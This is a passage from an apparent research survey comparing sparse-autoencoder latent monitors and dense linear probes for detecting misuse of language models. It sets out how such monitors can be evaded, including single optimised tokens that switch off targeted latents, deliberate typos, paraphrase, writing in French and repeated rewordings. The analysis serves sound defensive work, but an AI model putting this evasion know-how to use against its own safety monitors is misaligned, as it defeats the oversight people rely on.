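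This happens because, when 128 latents can be active, the last few places before the cutoff go to weak latents with nearly equal values, and a slight rewording changes their order. Under paraphrase, 94% of the active latents closest to the cutoff dropped out, compared with 0.6% of those furthest above it. Part of the decline with k may therefore come from including weak latents that a smaller k would have excluded, rather than from strongly active latents becoming less reliable.

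These rates may not apply to a monitor, for two reasons. Huang and colleagues averaged the activations of each text into one vector before encoding it, whereas most monitors encode each token separately. They also left out latents active on less than 0.5% of activations, and a latent for a particular kind of attack may well be that rare in ordinary text.

Their repair adds a term to SAE training to keep the latents that were active on the original text ranked above their nearest competitors on the paraphrase. On new texts, it raised the share of rare latents that stayed active from 46.7% to 55.5%. The gain hardly carried over to other models. The share rose 1.7 points on Qwen2.5-1.5B, where it was already 93%, and fell 0.8 points on Gemma-2-9B. A monitor can remove the competition between latents by using a fixed threshold for each one, as Tillman and Mossing did, although a latent close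 to its threshold can still become inactive.

### Changes that barely move the code

A change of meaning can be clear in the activation and faint in the latents. Balogh (2026), in *A Symmetry-Matching Approach to Blind-Spot Reduction in Sparse Autoencoders*, measured this with pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, such as a negation or a number. If z is the code of the first sentence and z′ that of the second, the response is

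D = ||z′ − z|| / ||z||

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A small D means that the edit hardly changes the code. The tests covered GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 2.5 3B, with SAEs of 4,096 latents and 600 sentence pairs of sixteen kinds.

The clearest result comes from Balogh, who trained probes to recognise negation in Qwen and tested them on sentence templates not used in training. The probe's AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one, was 1.00 on the activation and 0.85 on the SAE code, so the SAE had lost part of the distinction. A monitor that reads the SAE code could therefore confuse instructions to mix two chemicals with a warning never to mix them.

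Balogh's remedy penalises SAEs that respond strongly to some edits and weakly to others. The penalty is the Gini coefficient, the average difference between all pairs of responses divided by twice their mean. It is 0.25 for responses of 0.1 and 0.3, and also for responses of 0.01 and 0.03, so a low coefficient doesn't guarantee strong responses. Balogh therefore checked the weakest fifth of responses separately. They rose in all three models, with almost no change in reconstruction on general text.

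The benefit for probes was less certain. AUROC on the negation test rose from 0.85 to 0.91, but a related measure of how confidently the probes separated the sentences improved by amounts that could be due to chance. On chest X-ray reports that differed only in left versus right, the corresponding measure got worse for Gemma 2. The dictionaries were also small, with about two to five latents per activation coordinate. JumpReLU SAEs of the same size had almost the same weaknesses as the ReLU ones, which suggests that changing the activation function is not enough to remove them.

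### Would random latents do as well?

The latents discussed so far have been incomplete or unreliable versions of real concepts. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) asked whether the usual tests can even show that an SAE has found the model's own features.

The first test used artificial activations with 100 coordinates, built from 3,200 known features, about 20 of them present at a time. Some features were common and most were rare, as in real models. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the true features, and BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs (the last learn nested dictionaries of increasing size) recovered only 7% to 9%. The recovered features were almost all among the most frequent, which is a problem for an operator looking for rare misuse. The artificial features occurred independently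 of each other, unlike those in a language model, so the exact percentages may not carry over to real models.

The second experiment used real activations, mainly from Gemma-2-2B. Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with baseline versions that had part of the network fixed at random values or kept close to them. The baselines scored slightly lower than ordinary SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and classification with a single latent (0.69 against 0.72), and slightly higher on editing specific facts in the model (0.73 against 0.72).

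Calling these baselines "random" understates how much some of them had learned. In the mildest version, each decoder direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. That allows a learned component of length up to 0.6, which is large compared with the cosine of about 0.02 that two random directions in this model typically have. The editing score fell to about 0.6 when the decoder directions were completely frozen.

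For a monitor, the frozen-encoder baseline is the most informative, because the encoder row determines when a latent fires. In one comparison, the best single latent with a random encoder row had an accuracy of 0.65, compared with 0.70 for a trained SAE and 0.50 for guessing. With 73,728 latents to choose from, some will match a concept by luck. But only about 30% of the latents with random encoder rows scored above 0.7 on the interpretability test, so training the encoder does contribute something.

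That test can also overlook cases a latent misses. A language model must distinguish 50 texts that activate the latent from 50 random texts that do not. Few random texts mention grenades, so a weapons latent that misses grenades could still score very well. Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on SAEs. An operator should therefore treat a convincing label as a reason to test the latent. This means using labelled attacks to count the misses and checking whether the model can still carry out the behaviour when the latent is off. If it can, an adversary does not need to preserve whatever the latent responds to.

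### Recovering what is missing

SAE developers can train the dictionary on a narrower subject, enlarge it, or score the reconstruction error directly. Tests on ordinary text have measured how much of the activation these remedies recover, but not how well they work against someone trying to evade the monitor.

O'Neill and colleagues took the first route, training JumpReLU SAEs for two Gemma 2 models on about 195,000 medical questions and answers. Compared with general-purpose SAEs of the same size, the medical SAEs explained roughly 15% to 20% more variance, and less of their remaining error was linearly predictable. An SAE trained on cyber misuse might likewise devote latents to distinctions that a general one misses. However, the adversary chooses the subject and style of the text, and a request written as a story may fall outside the domain where a specialised SAE works well.

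Larger dictionaries reduce the linearly predictable part of the error, but they don't reduce the nonlinear part when the number of active latents is fixed. Large SAEs also tend to fail on the same tokens as small ones. Some of their extra latents represent new concepts, while others split concepts that a smaller SAE covered with one latent. When Huang and colleagues went from 16,384 to 65,536 latents on Gemma-2-9B, with k fixed at 64, rare latents became slightly less stable under paraphrase and the share of latents that ever fired fell from 76% to 52%.

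A monitor could raise an alarm whenever the SAE's error ε is long, because an attack may be something the SAE cannot represent. But harmless text on an unusual subject can also produce a long error. A linear probe on h predicts most of the variation in the error's squared length, so on ordinary text this monitor would act much like another dense linear probe, trained to recognise unfamiliar text instead of harm.

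The other option is to train a probe on the latents and the error vector together. This probe can reproduce any dense linear probe exactly by giving latent i the weight w·d_i and the error the weight w, as the formula at the start of this section shows. The operator can then see how much of each alarm comes from named latents and how much from the error. But with those weights the monitor has the same boundary and margin as the dense probe, so any input that evades one evades the other.

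## How small changes of wording affect latents and probes

Chat users can change only the text, so a monitor's robustness in practice depends on how far a small edit moves the activation and how much that movement changes the score. Researchers have tested SAE latents mainly with single-word changes, and dense probes with typing errors and rounding errors. The tests use different models, texts and measures, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

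### Changing one token

Li and colleagues measured how much of the sparse code an adversary can change by editing one token. They used three open models from 2024: Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B with JumpReLU SAEs, and Llama 3 8B with a TopK SAE. The SAEs had between 16,000 and 131,000 latents. Each test paired a text with an unrelated one from the same dataset.

| Dataset | Original text | Unrelated text | Typical length in tokens |
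|---|---|---|---:|
| AdvBench | Harmful request | Harmless question | 10–20 |
| AG News | Business headline | Sports headline | 5–10 |
| SST2 | Positive film review | Negative film review | 10–20 |
| Art & Science | Art or humanities | Science or technology | 20–30 |

For each combination of dataset, model and SAE, the experiment used 200 pairs of texts whose sparse codes had little in common. Each text was followed by the phrase "The previous sentence is about", and the SAE was read only at the last token. An edit could replace one token of the text or add one at the end, with the new token chosen by optimisation.

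Their main measure is overlap, the share of the k most active latents that two texts have in common. They set k to the number of latents active on the unrelated text. If k is 60 and two texts share 15 of their top latents, the overlap is 25%.

On harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, one new token reduced the overlap in top latents between the edited text and its original from 100% to roughly 20–30%. When the aim was to imitate an unrelated text, one token nearly doubled the overlap with that text. For example, a request for a tutorial on insider trading shared 28.7% of its top latents with a question about analog watches before the edit and 57.9% after it. The other models and datasets showed similar trends. These averages cover every position in the text, including those where an edit did little, so they probably understate what an adversary could do by choosing the best position.

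An SAE-latent monitor depends on particular latents, so Li and colleagues also tried to switch chosen latents on or off, five per text. They succeeded with over 60% of them, and with about 90% when trying to switch an active latent off. In the headline "Colgate to cut workforce", one new token moved a latent from fourth most active to 1,247th. The only consistent failures were in switching on the latents with the lowest values, most likely because many of them never fire on any text. These failures do little to protect an SAE-latent monitor, since evading it means switching latents off.

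Latents with clear labels could be switched off too. Li and colleagues picked latents with consistent meanings from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of labelled latents, and switched them off in the sentences that activated them most strongly. One latent fires on verbs such as "hurled" and "fled". Changing a word much earlier in the sentence stopped it from firing on "hurled", even though the verb was still there.

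Edits made for one model also disrupted the sparse codes of other models, though less strongly, so an adversary could scramble a code without access to the model behind it. This result doesn't show that an adversary could switch off a particular latent the same way, because latents in different models have different meanings and Li and colleagues tested transfer only for the code as a whole.

Li and colleagues, who presented the study at the EACL computational linguistics conference in March 2026, conclude that sparse codes without further processing might be "ill-suited for applications in model monitoring and oversight". Their evidence is strongest against monitors that rely on one latent. It concerns changes to the sparse code, but evasion also requires the model to keep up the behaviour. Many of the new tokens were stray words or fragments of program code, and in the insider-trading example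 the new token replaced the verb "commit". The models' summaries of the edited texts rarely reflected the new token, which suggests that the edits preserved the topic. But the tests did not measure whether the models would still have answered the harmful requests.

### Dense probes on the same texts

A large change in the latents might only mean that the activation's meaning had changed. To check this, Li and colleagues trained a dense linear probe for each dataset and model to recognise the original category, such as harmful requests or business news. Every probe was at least 90% accurate on the original texts. The researchers then ran each probe on 600 edited texts and measured how many percentage points its false negative rate rose.

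| Model | AdvBench | AG News | SST2 | Art & Science |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.3 | 1.8 | 4.5 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.3 | 0.0 |

The edits raised the dense probes' miss rate by at most 4.5 percentage points, and by at most 2.3 points for harmful requests. So after most edits the activation still contained enough information to identify the category, even though the set of active latents had changed greatly.

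The texts in the table were optimised against the SAE without regard to the probe, so the table does not show that dense probes are harder to evade. For the probe, these texts are a transferred attack, and they may move the activations very little along the probe's direction w. With the 3,584 coordinates of Gemma 2 9B, a displacement in a random direction typically has a component along w of about 1/√3,584, or one sixtieth, of its length. Real edits do not move activations in random directions, so this is only a rough guide. Still, a dense probe could pass this test easily and fail against an adversary who optimised the text to lower the probe's score.

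The SAE's test was also much harder than the probe's. The same latents had to stay at the top of a list of thousands, whereas the probe only had to give the same answer to one broad question. A probe trained on SAE latents with the same labels might also have given stable answers, since it can use any latents that still indicate the category.

Li and colleagues take the small losses as evidence that their edits barely affected the model's activations. The probe results support only the narrower claim that few activations crossed the probes' decision boundary. The activations could have moved far in other directions without changing the probes' classifications.

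### Ordinary synonyms

Li and colleagues also tested unoptimised edits. GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote 50 versions of each text, each replacing one token with a synonym. Across five combinations of model and SAE, 66.2% to 73.4% of the overlap with the original remained, and none of the selected latents changed status.

A synonym changed about 30% of the top latents but switched off none of the strongest ones. This fits the paraphrase tests by Huang and colleagues, in which the latents nearest the cutoff were the most likely to drop out. In seven layers of GPT-2, a latent's distance from the cutoff predicted whether it would drop out, with an AUROC between 0.73 and 0.85. One rare latent that had barely made the top 128 fell to 155th place after a paraphrase that preserved the sentence's content.

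Their SAEs were all TopK, while four of the five in the synonym test used JumpReLU, in which a latent can be active whatever its rank. But overlap counts only the top k latents, and a JumpReLU latent can stay active yet drop out of the top k because others have risen above it. The 30% loss therefore probably overstates how many latents switched off.

A monitor on a strongly active SAE latent should keep working when an honest user happens to choose a different word. The results are much less reassuring about adversaries, because one optimised token switched off about 90% of such latents. Li and colleagues attacked one latent at a time, so their results do not show how often a single token could switch off several monitored latents at once.

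A full SAE probe is exposed to the turnover among weak latents, but much of it may cancel out. Suppose 60 latents are active and a synonym replaces 18 of them with others, which makes 36 changes. Suppose also that each change raises or lowers the score by 0.1. If the signs are random, the score typically moves by

0.1 × √36 = 0.6

If all 36 changes lower the score, it falls by 3.6. A text that scores 2 above the threshold will stay above it after almost any synonym swap, but an adversary who makes 28 of the 36 changes lower the score can bring it down to the threshold. An adversary can't set each latent separately, so how close a real edit can come to 3.6 depends on the SAE and the probe's weights.

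The general pattern predates language-model SAEs. *Sensitivity of sparse codes to image distortions* (2022) argued that sparse codes of handwritten digits may be more sensitive than the raw pixels to small distortions of the image.

### Readable latents that miss their own concept

The synonym test began with latents that were already active, but an operator also needs to know how reliably a latent fires on new texts about the same thing. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 snippets that activated a latent and had it write ten similar ones, without showing it any label for the latent. They counted how many of the new texts activated the latent.

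In Google's SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, the average was 92–94% with 65,000 latents and 85–87% with a million. Wider SAEs did worse in all seven designs that Tian and colleagues tried. In Li and colleagues' synonym test, the wider SAE for each Gemma model retained two or three points less overlap, which hints at the same effect.

Some latents did worse than the averages suggest, despite having excellent labels. Of 1,347 latents that scored at least 0.9 on an automatic interpretability test, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts, including 23 that fired on at most a fifth. Flaws in the texts don't explain these failures. In a blind comparison, people judged 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a latent to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of further real examples.

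These rates are probably optimistic for a misuse monitor. Tian and colleagues excluded latents that were too rare to supply 15 examples and latents that often failed to fire on shortened versions of their own examples. In the million-latent SAEs, these filters removed 79% of the sample.

Tian and colleagues found that latents became more reliable when the SAE allowed more of them to be active at once. This also seems to conflict with the results of Huang and colleagues, who found that rare latents became less reliable. Differences between the tests could explain this. Tian and colleagues encoded tokens one at a time and wrote new texts, whereas Huang and colleagues averaged each text's activations and paraphrased the original.

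### Typing errors and dense probes

Dense probes can be fragile too, even without an attack. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) trained a linear probe to recognise malicious prompts from the final-layer activations of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model. They used about 168,000 prompts from 29 public datasets. The probe used only the activations at the last token of the user's message.

They then added common typing slips near the end of each message, such as hitting a neighbouring key or typing a full stop instead of a question mark, with an average of 3.3 character edits per message. At a false positive rate of 1%, the share of malicious prompts that the probe missed rose from 2.6% to 14.6%. Adjusting the threshold alone could not recover the original performance.

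The size of the displacement explains much of this. At the mistyped token, a single typo rotated the activation by an average of 43° to 56° in three model families, while its length hardly changed. For an activation of length R, a rotation by an angle θ moves it by

2R sin(θ/2)

which comes to between 0.73R and 0.94R at those angles. One wrong letter can thus move the activation by most of its own length. The effect fades quickly, falling below 15% of its original size about ten tokens later. A probe that reads the last token is therefore most exposed to errors near the end of the message.

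Making the classifier more complex did not help. A probe with one hidden layer lost 12.5 points and the linear probe lost 12.0 when both read the same token. Reading more tokens helped a great deal when the errors were near the end, but it did not always help when David and colleagues put a typo in every second word. The table gives the loss in percentage points at a false positive rate of 1%.

| Probe | Tokens read | Errors near the end | Errors in every second word |
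|---|---|---:|---:|
| Linear | Last | 12.0 | 6.9 |
| Linear, mean | Last 16 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, mean | All | 0.3 | 16.8 |
| Attention | All | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| Maximum | All | 0.5 | 3.9 |

Mean pooling over the whole message dilutes the effect of a few bad tokens, but when half the words contain errors, few clean tokens are left to offset them. Attention and maximum pooling can still give most weight to the usable tokens.

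David and colleagues also found a way to make the probe that reads one token more robust to typos. They appended a fixed text of about 30 tokens after the user's message, read the activation at its end, and discarded the extra text before the model replied. The probe then caught 99.3% of clean malicious prompts and 98.7% of mistyped ones, so typos lowered its detection rate by 0.6 points instead of 12.0. Training the original probe on mistyped examples helped less, leaving a drop of 3.7 points.

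The remedy looks weaker on unfamiliar data. On datasets that David and colleagues had left out of training, moving the readout raised detection of clean malicious prompts from 38.9% to 47.2%, but typing errors then lowered detection by 4.5 points instead of 3.5. They ran all the probe tests on one model and one layer, so the size of these effects in other models and layers is uncertain.

The experiment does not favour sparse monitors, because an SAE that reads the same token receives the same displaced activation. It does suggest another reason to be cautious about Li and colleagues' comparison. They read activations after a short fixed phrase, which is similar to David and colleagues' remedy but uses far less text. Their dense probes probably read that position too, in which case the phrase may have protected them from part of the disturbance. A dense probe at the last token of the user's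 own text might have degraded more.

Typos can also affect the behaviour that the monitor is meant to catch. An AI judge compared the models' replies to clean and mistyped prompts and found that the replies reflected the same reading of the prompt's intent in 94.6% of pairs. In 294 pairs with a harmful prompt, the typos turned a refusal into compliance 15 times and compliance into a refusal 12 times. So an adversary who makes deliberate typos may weaken both the monitor and the model's refusal without knowing anything about either.

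### The same text with different rounding

The same text can produce different activations. Graphics processors may add numbers in a different order when the batch size (the number of texts processed together) changes, and the order affects rounding. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) tested whether this matters for linear and nonlinear probes on three open models. He trained 768 probes under one configuration and evaluated them under others, varying the batch size and numerical precision.

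The accuracy of probes that read the prompt never changed by more than 0.47 points, and only 0.076% of their individual classifications changed. With bfloat16, a common low-precision number format, changing the batch size moved activations by roughly 0.5% to 1.3% of their length, much less than a typo moves the activation at the mistyped token.

Probes that read the model's own output were less consistent. By the twentieth generated token, 2.8% of verdicts differed between two runs, almost always because the text had changed. Where both runs produced the same tokens at the positions Khatri checked, only 0.15% of verdicts changed, compared with 12.9% where the tokens differed. When two words are almost equally likely, a rounding error can change which one the model generates. The model then continues with a different sentence, so the probe reads different input.

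Most of these changes did not show up in average accuracy. At the twentieth token, accuracy moved by 0.31 points, about a ninth of the share of verdicts that changed, because almost as many verdicts went from negative to positive as from positive to negative. A changed verdict matters to an operator investigating one user, even if another user's verdict offsets it in the average.

Khatri tested probes on spam detection and film review sentiment. He expects safety probes to be more sensitive, since they run at low false positive rates on harder cases. All the probes he tested read raw activations. Rounding could affect a TopK SAE more, because some latents are nearly tied at its cutoff, but a probe's final classification might still not change.

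### Sensitivity is an average and evasion is a search

All these tests measure sensitivity, which is how much a monitor's reading changes under a given kind of edit. For a text x and a collection Q of ordinary edits, one can write

sensitivity = share of edits x′ drawn from Q that change the verdict

To evade a monitor, an adversary needs only one text that keeps the behaviour and stays below the threshold. How sensitive a monitor is to wording therefore doesn't determine how hard it is to evade. A monitor that never raises an alarm is completely insensitive to wording, but anyone can evade it. Conversely, an operator might watch many latents and raise an alarm whenever any of them fires. Each rewording of a harmful request could change which latents fire, but the monitor would still be hard to evade if at least one always did.

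Sensitivity also includes changes in both directions, but only lost alarms help an adversary. Khatri's probes gained about as many alarms as they lost. In David and colleagues' tests, typing errors lowered the scores of malicious prompts more than they raised those of harmless ones, which makes that kind of sensitivity more useful for evasion.

Repeated attempts can turn a small average into a large risk. If each rewording has an independent 1% chance of getting past the monitor with the behaviour intact, the chance that at least one of 100 rewordings succeeds is

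1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Real rewordings of a text don't have independent chances of evading a monitor, because a text that scores far above the threshold may stay above it after every rewording, while one that scores just above it falls below after a few.

Li and colleagues ran two tests that each changed a single token. Swapping in synonyms switched off none of the most active latents, while choosing the token by optimisation switched off about 90% of the targeted latents. Part of that difference arises because optimisation can use tokens that make no sense in the sentence, and an adversary limited to real synonyms might do much worse. Still, the synonym result gave no way to predict how well optimisation would work.

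That study tested the dense probes only on edits aimed at the SAE. To compare how hard each kind of probe is to evade, researchers would have to optimise edits separately against a dense probe and an SAE probe with the same training labels and false positive rate, and count only the edited texts that still get a harmful answer from the model.

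## Accuracy of sparse and dense probes on familiar and unfamiliar data

If a monitor misses 20% of the harmful requests that the model would answer, an adversary can evade it by sending plainly worded harmful requests until one gets through. The miss rate without any attack is therefore a lower limit on how often a capable adversary succeeds, because the adversary can always fall back on the plain request. A deliberate attack may succeed much more often, so even a very accurate monitor may be easy to evade.

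Most comparisons of sparse and dense probes report AUROC. A high AUROC can hide many misses, because it averages over all thresholds, while an operator uses a single threshold with few false alarms. Suppose the scores of harmful and harmless texts follow two bell curves of equal width, with centres d standard deviations apart. Then

AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

share of harmful texts caught at a 1% false positive rate = Φ(d − 2.33)

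where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

| AUROC | Harmful texts missed at a 1% false positive rate |
|---:|---:|
| 0.999 | 2% |
| 0.996 | 8% |
| 0.95 | 50% |
| 0.912 | 66% |
| 0.838 | 82% |

Real scores rarely follow such regular curves, so these miss rates are approximate. Still, a drop of only 0.05 in AUROC can turn a monitor that catches nearly everything into one that misses half.

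### 113 classification tasks

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They trained probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on a newspaper's front page, whether one sentence follows from another, and whether a text contains the phrase "living room". The main model was Gemma 2 9B, with JumpReLU SAEs, and every probe in the main tests read only the last token of the text.

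The SAE probes used 16 or 128 latents, chosen by the difference between their average values in the two classes. The baselines were five methods applied to the raw activations: logistic regression, logistic regression on the main principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees, and small neural networks with one to three hidden layers.

With so many SAEs and settings to choose from, some SAE probe will beat the dense probes by luck on almost any test set. Kantamneni and colleagues guarded against this with a procedure called the "quiver of arrows". For each task, they trained all five dense methods, picked the one with the highest validation AUROC, and measured its AUROC on separate test data. They then added the SAE probes to the candidates and repeated the process. The change in test AUROC measures how much an operator gains from having SAE probes available.

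Adding an SAE probe to the available options can lower test AUROC. Suppose logistic regression has an AUROC of 0.90 on the validation data and 0.89 on the test data, while an SAE probe has 0.91 and 0.87. An operator who sees only the validation data picks the SAE probe and gets a test AUROC 0.02 lower than with logistic regression.

With plentiful, balanced training data, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected little benefit in this setting, since a dense probe with enough data can find a good direction. They hoped for more in harder conditions, where using only a few meaningful latents might keep a probe from fitting quirks of the training set.

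- For scarce data, they trained on as few as 2 examples and as many as 1,024.
- For class imbalance, they varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%.
- For label noise, they flipped up to half of the training labels at random.

Adding SAE probes didn't raise average performance in the first two conditions, although the procedure picked them on up to 40 tasks. Label noise also corrupts the validation data, so for that condition the researchers compared a 128-latent SAE probe directly with logistic regression on the activations. They found that the SAE probe was again no better on average. Tests on Llama 3.1 8B with TopK SAEs gave similar results overall.

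The procedure puts SAE probes at a small disadvantage, because each extra candidate is another chance to pick a probe that did well on the validation data by luck. But SAE probes also trailed on average when Kantamneni and colleagues compared the best probes of each kind directly. More seriously for a misuse monitor, most of the 113 tasks are unrelated to misuse, and the average may not predict the result on any one task.

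### How much of the difference comes from pooling

Some earlier studies had found that SAE probes outperformed dense probes. Kantamneni and colleagues traced part of that advantage to the number of tokens each probe could read. When all the probes read only the last token, SAE probes won on 2.2% of datasets. When the SAE probes instead used each latent's maximum over the whole text, their win rate on a sample of 60 datasets rose to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% once the dense probes could pool with attention and both kinds of probe could choose between pooling and the last token.

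The same point applies to Tillman and Mossing's finding that SAE probes beat dense probes on familiar data. They tested probes on GPT-4o in four tasks: detecting harassment, violence, wrong answers to factual questions, and positive film reviews. Max-pooled SAE probes generally beat dense probes that read the last token, except on film reviews when training data were scarce. Max-pooling the raw activations did little to help the dense probes, because a single coordinate of an activation has no particular meaning, so its maximum over a text is not very informative. An attention probe avoids that problem, but the comparison didn't include one.

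The SAE probes' advantage also didn't carry over reliably to unfamiliar data. For both harassment and violence, Tillman and Mossing tested a shift from English training data to other languages and a shift between single messages and longer conversations. In two of these four cases, an SAE probe did worse on the unfamiliar data than a dense probe with the same accuracy on familiar data. The SAE probes seem to have fallen behind mostly when the language changed, while the methods performed more alike when the format changed.

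Prompted probing also uses extra computation, but it did better on unfamiliar data, where it matched or beat ordinary dense probes in all four cases. The operator appends a question to the text, such as whether it contains violence, and a dense probe reads the activation at the end of that question. However, the model has to process the text again with the question attached, whereas an SAE probe can use activations the model has already computed.

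### The hypothesis that sparse probes overfit less

A dense probe has thousands of weights and can use any pattern that happens to separate the training examples. A probe limited to a few latents, each standing for a concept, might have to rely on what actually distinguishes harmful requests. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this idea, expecting sparse probes to be less accurate than dense probes on familiar data but more accurate on unfamiliar data.

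They divide the patterns a probe can learn into three kinds. Noise occurs only in the training examples, and with enough data a probe learns to ignore it. A spurious correlation holds throughout the original data source but not in others, as when all the harmful examples come from a dataset with unusual punctuation. True signal predicts harm in both the original source and other sources. Testing on held-out examples from the same source shows whether a probe has learned noise, but detecting spurious correlations requires data from another source.

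The probes had to recognise harmful intent in requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, whether or not the model would refuse them. The 4,046 training prompts included harmful requests inside four kinds of jailbreak, as well as harmful-looking prompts with an innocent purpose, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous instruction. The 3,850 unfamiliar prompts came from other datasets and used two new jailbreaks and two new innocent framings, so a probe that had only learned to recognise violent words or a familiar jailbreak should have failed.

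The dense linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training data, 1.0 on held-out data from the same sources and 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. Single latents from the original SAEs did much worse, even on the training data. After Smith and colleagues fine-tuned the SAEs on chat data, the best single latent came close to the dense probe in some cases but never matched it. K-sparse probes with five or more latents closed most of the gap on familiar data, and those with about 20 fitted the training set. But their performance fell more than the dense probe's when the jailbreaks and datasets changed, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicted. Fine-tuning the SAEs closed only about half the gap with the dense probe.

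The comparison was slightly unfair to the SAEs, because their latents had helped the researchers find and remove formatting differences that the dense probe might otherwise have learned. The test was also too easy to show where dense probes fail, since an AUROC of 0.999 leaves hardly any errors to study. The jailbreaks were fixed in advance, and nobody searched for wording that would lower the dense probe's score, so this was a transferred attack at most.

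### Why a few latents did not generalise

Smith and colleagues suggest several explanations for the result. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, however good the SAE is. The SAE may lack latents for some of the concepts that matter. Or it may have latents for spurious cues as well as real ones, in which case choosing a small number of latents does not exclude the spurious cues.

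Information lost in the SAEs' reconstruction explains part of the gap. A linear probe trained on the original SAEs' reconstruction, with every latent contributing, scored only 0.002 below the dense probe on familiar test data but 0.048 below it on unfamiliar prompts. An operator who tested only on familiar data would therefore have seen almost no drop in score. Under the bell-curve estimate, the 0.048 difference would raise the miss rate at a 1% false positive rate from about 2% to about half.

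Kantamneni and colleagues examined SAE probes that had failed under distribution shift to see whether spurious latents were also to blame. They had changed the test texts for eight tasks, for instance by translating them or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters, and SAE probes often performed worse than logistic regression on the activations. In the "living room" task, the best latent had an AUROC of 0.99 on English texts and 0.64 on French ones. It responded to living rooms and parlours, as its label indicated, but never fired on the French phrase.

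This latent represented the right concept too narrowly, rather than responding to a spurious cue, and a probe can't correct that narrowness by using fewer latents. If an operator built an SAE-latent monitor on a similar latent for a dangerous subject, a user could evade it by writing in French, as long as the model answers French requests.

Kantamneni and colleagues then asked OpenAI's o1 model to rank the latents in three failing probes by how relevant their labels were, and dropped the least relevant. AUROC on the unfamiliar data rose by 0.024 and 0.052 on two tasks and did not improve on the third. These gains are much smaller than the losses caused by the shift. The labels also did not always predict which latents would generalise. In the "living room" task, o1 gave its lowest ranking to a latent labelled as responding to laboratory equipment, but that latent did marginally better on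 French texts than the one for living rooms.

Vague human labels could still explain some of the gap, since people disagree about what counts as harmful. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) removes that possibility by using artificial activations built from known features. Logistic regression on the activations reached an average F1 score of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, while the best type of SAE peaked at about 0.88. F1 combines misses and false alarms into one number, and a perfect score is 1. Imperfect SAEs can therefore produce a sizeable gap even when every concept is clearly defined. It is uncertain how much of the gap for harmful intent has the same cause.

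### A favourable case: from synthetic to real text

The strongest evidence for SAE probes comes from Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025), which describes probes that find names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to the AI agents of Rakuten, a Japanese internet company. Goodfire sells interpretability services, so it had a commercial interest in the outcome. But it also reports where other methods did better, and Rakuten deployed the SAE probes.

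To protect customers' privacy, the developers trained all the probes on messages written by a language model and tested them on real ones. The real messages varied more in length and format and contained a different mix of personal details. Llama 3.1 8B processed each message alongside the agent's own model, and the probes classified every token from its activation at a middle layer.

On real messages, the SAE probes found a larger share of the personal details than the dense probes did, and their performance dropped much less between synthetic and real text. They also outperformed attention probes, though by a smaller margin. When the developers deliberately mislabelled some of the training data, SAE probes generally still performed better, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had found that they gave no benefit on average under label noise. The overfitting hypothesis predicts this pattern.

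An exception was English-only synthetic data with correct labels, where the SAE probes did not outperform the dense ones. A smaller text classifier, fine-tuned for the task, also matched the SAE probes when a detection had to cover exactly the right words, and beat them when covering half of the item was enough.

Several differences from the negative studies could account for the result.

An email address is visible in its tokens, so one or a few latents could plausibly capture it, whereas harmful intent depends on how the parts of a request fit together. Smith and colleagues note that earlier successes for SAEs also tended to involve fairly simple concepts.

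The messages were in English and Japanese, and Goodfire had trained its main SAE on text in both languages, so that SAE could have learned latents useful for Japanese. The "living room" latent, by contrast, was tested in a language on which it did not activate.

The SAE had 32,768 latents, or eight per activation coordinate, whereas most of the earlier work used about 32 per coordinate. Goodfire suggests that larger dictionaries split concepts more finely and so generalise less well from small training sets.

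The SAE probe used a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and the dense probe used boosted trees. A decision tree splits the data on one input at a time. This suits latents, which may be individually meaningful, better than raw coordinates, which usually aren't. The developers had also tried logistic regression and kept the classifier that worked best for each kind of input, so the dense probe used trees because they worked better than logistic regression.

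Goodfire's hypotheses are that the concept is token-level, that the language or the size of the SAE matters, and that its distribution shift was larger. No experiment has separated their effects. For evasion, the most important difference is that customers who type their address into a chat are not trying to hide it. The SAE probes worked under a large shift, but nobody had designed that shift to defeat them.

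### Holding out whole datasets

The ranking can also change with the model. For *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) collected about 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets. The prompts included harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a secret password, instructions hidden in emails or tool outputs, and harmless text. Fomin tested on each dataset in turn after training on all the others, whereas ordinary cross-validation takes training and test examples from the same datasets.

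On Llama 3.1 8B, this lowered the dense linear probe's AUROC from 0.996 to 0.912. The SAE probe's AUROC on held-out datasets was 0.838. The dense probe used the model's last layer, and the SAE probe used an earlier one. A dense probe at the SAE's layer was about as accurate as the one at the last layer, so the difference in layers doesn't explain the gap.

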